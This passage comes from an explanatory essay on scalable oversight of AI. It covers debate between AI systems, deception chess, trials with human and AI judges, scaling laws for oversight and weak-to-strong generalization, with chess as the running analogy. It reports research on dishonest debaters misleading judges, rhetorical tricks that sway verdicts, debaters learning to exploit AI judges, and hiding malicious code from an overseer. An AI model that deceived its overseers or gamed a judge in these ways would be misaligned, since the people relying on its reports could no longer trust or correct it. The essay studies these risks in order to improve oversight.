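2. The opponent can expose the flaw in a debate short enough to follow.
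3. The judge can assess the last step of that debate.
4. The judge decides on that basis, and not on prior beliefs or on which side sounds better.

Irving and colleagues' central claim about debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, training should push both debaters toward honesty. They say that only experiments can show whether it is true in a given setting.

Their main example is Go. When the program AlphaZero recommends a move, a much weaker player can't judge it. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply, the first copy can answer the reply, and so on until the game ends, when even a novice can see who has the higher score. The example is sound, but Go automatically satisfies the assumptions about the judge, because the rules determine who won and persuasive arguments can't change the score.

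The example is also less informative about individual moves than it may seem. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that an amateur can easily tell who won a game but will struggle to identify the mistakes, even with the whole game available. A finished game is therefore evidence about the first move only to the extent that both sides played well afterwards.

#### Finding the flaw

Irving and colleagues suggest running both debaters on the same network, so that neither can tell lies too subtle for the other to refute. But two copies of a network have the same blind spots. KataGo, for example, overlooks the danger to a surrounded ring of its own stones. If two copies of it debated whether the ring was safe, neither would be likely to warn the judge.

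An honest debater may also need too much computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the original theory relied on an honest debater who could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed forms of debate in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

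#### Keeping it short

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. If each chess position has 30 legal moves, there are about 656 billion possible sequences for the next eight half-moves. A debate shows the judge one of these sequences, in which each side picks its best reply at every turn.

Irving and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million, and Bob thinks the total is wrong. Alice must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

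By the same kind of reasoning, they prove that a judge limited to quick checks could use debate to settle any question in a large class of problems called PSPACE, if the debaters play perfectly. The class includes finding perfect play in any game with a reasonable limit on its length.

The method works for primes because the two halves only need to be added together. Many real judgments require weighing different kinds of evidence, and Irving and colleagues say they don't know whether debate gives the right result in such cases. They also worry about a hundred-statement debate in which the judge can follow any three statements in a row but loses track of the whole.

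Debates are also harder to judge when outcomes depend on chance. If a plan succeeds 80% of the time, an opponent can describe one of the futures in which it fails. Every step of the story will be plausible, and the judge can't tell from one story how rare that failure is. The 2018 paper left this problem open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later extended debate to AI systems whose behavior involves chance.

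#### Assessing the last step

Almost any player can assess a line that ends in checkmate, but few can reliably assess one that ends with a claim about how many pawns White is ahead, as the tournament players in Lebanon showed. Chess debaters can keep playing until the result is obvious, whereas two systems arguing about a ten-year research plan can't carry it out in front of the judge.

Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater for showing that a question is too hard to settle. For example, a debater could claim that a game will last more than 100 moves and then prove it by surviving that long. This outcome would be much better than a confident wrong verdict, though the judge would still not know which move was best.

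The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater could pick misleading pixels but could not lie about them, which made its job harder than it would be in a conversation.

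### Two games of deception chess

In 2023, volunteers tried a related experiment they called deception chess. A weak player faced a chess program with advice from three stronger players. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. None of them used an engine.

In the first game, the player was rated roughly 700 points below the advisers and perhaps 400 below the program. Without help, a player 400 points weaker has an expected score of about 9%, but the player won.

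However, the player had not worked out whom to trust, and afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. That adviser had suggested mostly good moves in the first half to gain trust, and had correctly argued against a tempting queen move that the honest adviser recommended. Later, the honest adviser proposed a pawn advance that gave up material to reach a simpler, winning endgame. Everyone found this suspicious, and the player chose another move, which also won. The player made much the same mistake as the club player who rejects the sacrifice.

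The second player was new to chess and lost. The advisers could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead, so both sides argued from general principles, which are easy to cite in support of a bad move. Near the end, with time running short, a dishonest adviser suggested taking a rook. The honest adviser called the capture a horrible blunder, but the player took the rook and lost the queen.

One win in two games is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the player, the skill gap and the opponent. The second player was confused about chess notation and didn't realize there were two liars. The games are mainly useful for illustrating how a judge can reach a good result without identifying the honest side, and how an argument becomes vaguer when the judge can't follow the details.

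### Trials with human judges

Two much larger trials appeared in October 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the debate condition, two copies of the model defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for an assigned statement and answered questions.

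| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant. The result for individual judges is less impressive than it looks, because they started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused these judges into guessing at random, their accuracy would still have risen by 8.7 points, more than half of the actual gain. With about 90 judges in that group, their 57.6% accuracy after debate is also not clearly better than chance, though the voting results are.

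Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from the answers of people who had already read a debate. Individual judges across that whole pool were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added little. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Confidence was more useful, since judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, although they made only 28% of the judgments.

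Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the assumption that judges decide on the merits. They wrote AI debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick. It relied on a first impression, padded its case, used logical fallacies or put its points in needless jargon. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

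The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The 88 people who correctly noticed which side was using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. These results may somewhat overstate the danger, because the researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also never let both sides use tricks at once. Two debaters trained against each other would presumably both learn to use tricks, and the effects might partly cancel.

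Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and second in the other two, so the difference could also arise because the first two were easier.

Of the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others were right 46% of the time. Physical evidence in a detective story is something like a forced checkmate in chess, because both are parts of an argument that a layperson can check. The difference suggests that telling people to look for physical evidence might improve their verdicts, but the study did not test that.

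#### When the judge already knows the system's answer

In most real oversight, the judge knows what the system recommends and expects it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied 192 people in this position. They gave participants difficult questions that GPT-4, since superseded, answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always correct. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it.

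Reading both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Always agreeing with the model is hard to beat because the model is right 75% of the time. A 12-point improvement on the quarter of cases it gets wrong is canceled by a 4-point loss on the rest.

In a second study, participants could research the model's answers online. Afterwards, they were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Raters who look for evidence to support a plausible mistake will often find some, so extra time to check may do harm.

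Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an encouraging 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. They found that the participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it fails with a system that is better than they are at everything relevant.

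### How oversight changes with the skill gap

Researchers can't yet hire judges who are reliably weaker than people by a chosen amount, so they often use AI models of different strengths as judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early study of this kind, covering nine tasks with models that are now long superseded. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than a single adviser on every task. It also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see, but gave little or no advantage when the debaters had the same information as the judge and were only more capable.

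That last case applies to chess, because the club player sees the same board as the engine but needs help understanding it. Reviewing later studies, Carro and colleagues report that debate helps in this setting only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues also let the systems choose which answer to defend. A single adviser was equally convincing whether it chose the right or wrong answer, so training on the judges' decisions would reinforce its mistakes. In debates, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they also rejected slightly more right ones.

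Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the accuracy of verdicts is the wrong thing to measure. A judge who believes everything will be accurate as long as the system happens to tell the truth, but gives it no reason to. They measure how much more the system earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

score difference = log(belief in the true answer when the system argues for it) − log(belief in the false answer when the system argues for that)

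If the judge believes an honest system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in natural log probability is about 0.29. If the judge believes both with probability 0.8, the difference is 0, so the honest system scores no higher. This measure suits training better because training responds only to differences between scores. In a small test with 100 arithmetic problems and one AI judge, debate had the largest difference. Letting the judge question a single adviser did worse than having the judge answer alone, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead the judge.

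Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest and measured both sides with Elo ratings. If the overseer's rating at a particular game is G and the other system's is H, the overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then measured how each of these ratings rises with a model's general ability, and the pattern varied between games. In one game, an attacking system hides a malicious feature in a program and an overseer looks for it. Greater ability helped the attackers considerably and the overseers very little. In debate, greater ability helped the judges, while the debaters' success at defeating them stayed flat.

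A large gap in ability can be split into steps, with a trusted system overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of ten steps independently works 95% of the time, all ten work only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for an overall gap of 400 points in general ability.

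| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a secret traitor in a group) | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI escape | 9.4% |

Success rates fall further as the system under oversight gets stronger. Debate looks best by far, but its judge chooses between two sides and would win about half of single rounds by guessing. The games are also simplified, and people often found the hidden code in particular obvious. The success rates shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but they suggest that a method that works at one skill gap may fail at a larger one.

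### Learning more than the teacher knows

Developers could also leave the judge's mistakes in the data and hope that the strong system learns to see past them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this hope by replacing the human judge with a weak AI model. They trained the weak model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct answers:

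gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A student scores 0 if it only imitates its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after seeing the correct answers. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically scored around 0.5. An adjustment that gave more weight to the model's own confident answers raised this to nearly 0.8.

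The researchers also used chess puzzles, in which the model must find the best move. Students again outperformed their teachers, but *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that recovery was high when the teacher was only a little weaker than the student and lower when the gap was larger. Burns and colleagues got their best chess results by training a series of increasingly large models, each on the labels of the one before.

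A student can outdo its teacher because it may already know the subject. Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels only have to indicate to a strong model that the task is to find good moves, not teach it chess. But the labels also fit the task of finding the moves the teacher would choose. Suppose a club player labels 1,000 positions and mislabels only 50, all of which contain a sound sacrifice. A student that looks for the best move agrees with 950 labels, while one that imitates club players agrees with all 1,000, so collecting more labels favors imitation even more.

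#### Chess puzzles again

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) repeated the chess test with two families of small open models, using the smallest model in each family as the teacher. The table gives the results for the largest students.

| | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6.9% | 28.5% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Student trained on filtered labels | 44.1% | 41.5% |
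| Student trained on correct labels | 39.9% | 54.5% |
| Gap recovered without filtering | 95% | 38% |

A teacher with 6.9% accuracy produced a student with 38.1% accuracy. The teacher's wrong moves may have been mostly scattered, which would have left the student no pattern in them to copy. The OLMo 2 teacher was right four times as often, yet its student did no better than the first and fell well short of what correct labels would have achieved. Its mistakes may have been more consistent, but this is a guess, because the two model families differ in many other ways. None of the models could solve the puzzles before training, and part of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format the test required.

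To filter the labels, the researchers trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label was correct, then kept only those it rated most likely to be correct. With the Qwen3 teacher, about 95% of the kept labels were correct. When each student became the teacher of the next larger one, the final student reached 48.2%, a better result than training on the correct answers gave. Some of the moves marked wrong in the puzzle collection were good alternatives, but choosing better examples explained most of the gain.

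The filter tended to keep easier puzzles. In effect, it kept positions the teacher could judge correctly and discarded many that it couldn't, leaving the student to work out the harder ones. Such a filter would be an excellent way to use a club player's judgments, if someone could build it. Training it requires examples with known answers, though these can be easier than the real task. In mathematics, a filter trained on one set of problems also worked on a harder set. A more basic obstacle is that nobody can read a human rater's internal activity as the filter requires.

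#### Does the student copy shared errors?

According to the 2026 paper *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the usual explanations for why a student outperforms its teacher are that it has more capacity, faces stronger penalties for complicated solutions, or stops training before it has absorbed all the teacher's mistakes. The paper adds that a student with none of these advantages can still do better than its teacher if it sees too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly.

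In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found that, in a simple neural network, the student corrects the teacher's wrong labels early in training but can get worse again if training continues. This is roughly what one would expect if the student learns the subject first and only later learns to reproduce the teacher's errors.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) distinguishes a teacher's random errors from its systematic ones, which majority voting also treats differently. In its analysis of linear models, a student can filter out the random errors, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent also limits the student. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, they prove that a student can improve on its teacher even when systematic error dominates, and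 that it sometimes learns at the best possible rate from a teacher that doesn't improve with more data.

These results are compatible because they involve different kinds of systematic error. In the work by Wu and colleagues, the error comes from how the teacher was fitted to its data, and the student can undo some of it with the right settings. A club player's distrust of sacrifices is a false belief about chess that shows up every time in the same kind of position. A student might overcome it by relying on its own knowledge, but no theorem here guarantees this.

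Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments may be too encouraging. First, their strong models had learned from text written by people, so they had already seen human-level work on most of the tasks, but nobody can supply examples of superhuman work. Second, future systems will know a lot about how people judge things, so they will learn to predict a rater's answers more easily than the strong models learned to imitate a small network.

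### AI systems as judges

If people can't follow a debate, developers could use AI judges instead, which are cheaper. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this approach with a weak AI judge that reads a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, then assigns a reward. Carro and colleagues mention two other training experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate reduced reward exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback.

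Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges, with less success than with people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges started with far more knowledge than the human participants, which left them less room to improve and more room to get worse.

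AI judges on panels tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of three different models, the pattern reversed: lone correct judges gave up their answer 18.7% of the time, and lone wrong judges corrected theirs 25.8% of the time. That reversal could be chance, but it was much clearer in panels of seven. Using different models therefore seems worthwhile, even though the nine models Kohli tested shared so many errors that they were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

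AI judges may also have to assess work that is better than their own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks as the group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A model judging such work might prefer its own output to a better human version.

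A model might prefer its own work to better human work for two reasons. It might favor writing that resembles its own, in which case developers could use a different model as the judge. Or it might fail to recognize what makes the human work better, just as the club player fails to see the attack behind the sacrifice. Other models with the same limitation would then agree with it. Developers could distinguish between the two reasons by asking the model to compare the human work with another model's output of the same quality as its own. If it still preferred the weaker work, a preference for its own style could not be the whole explanation.
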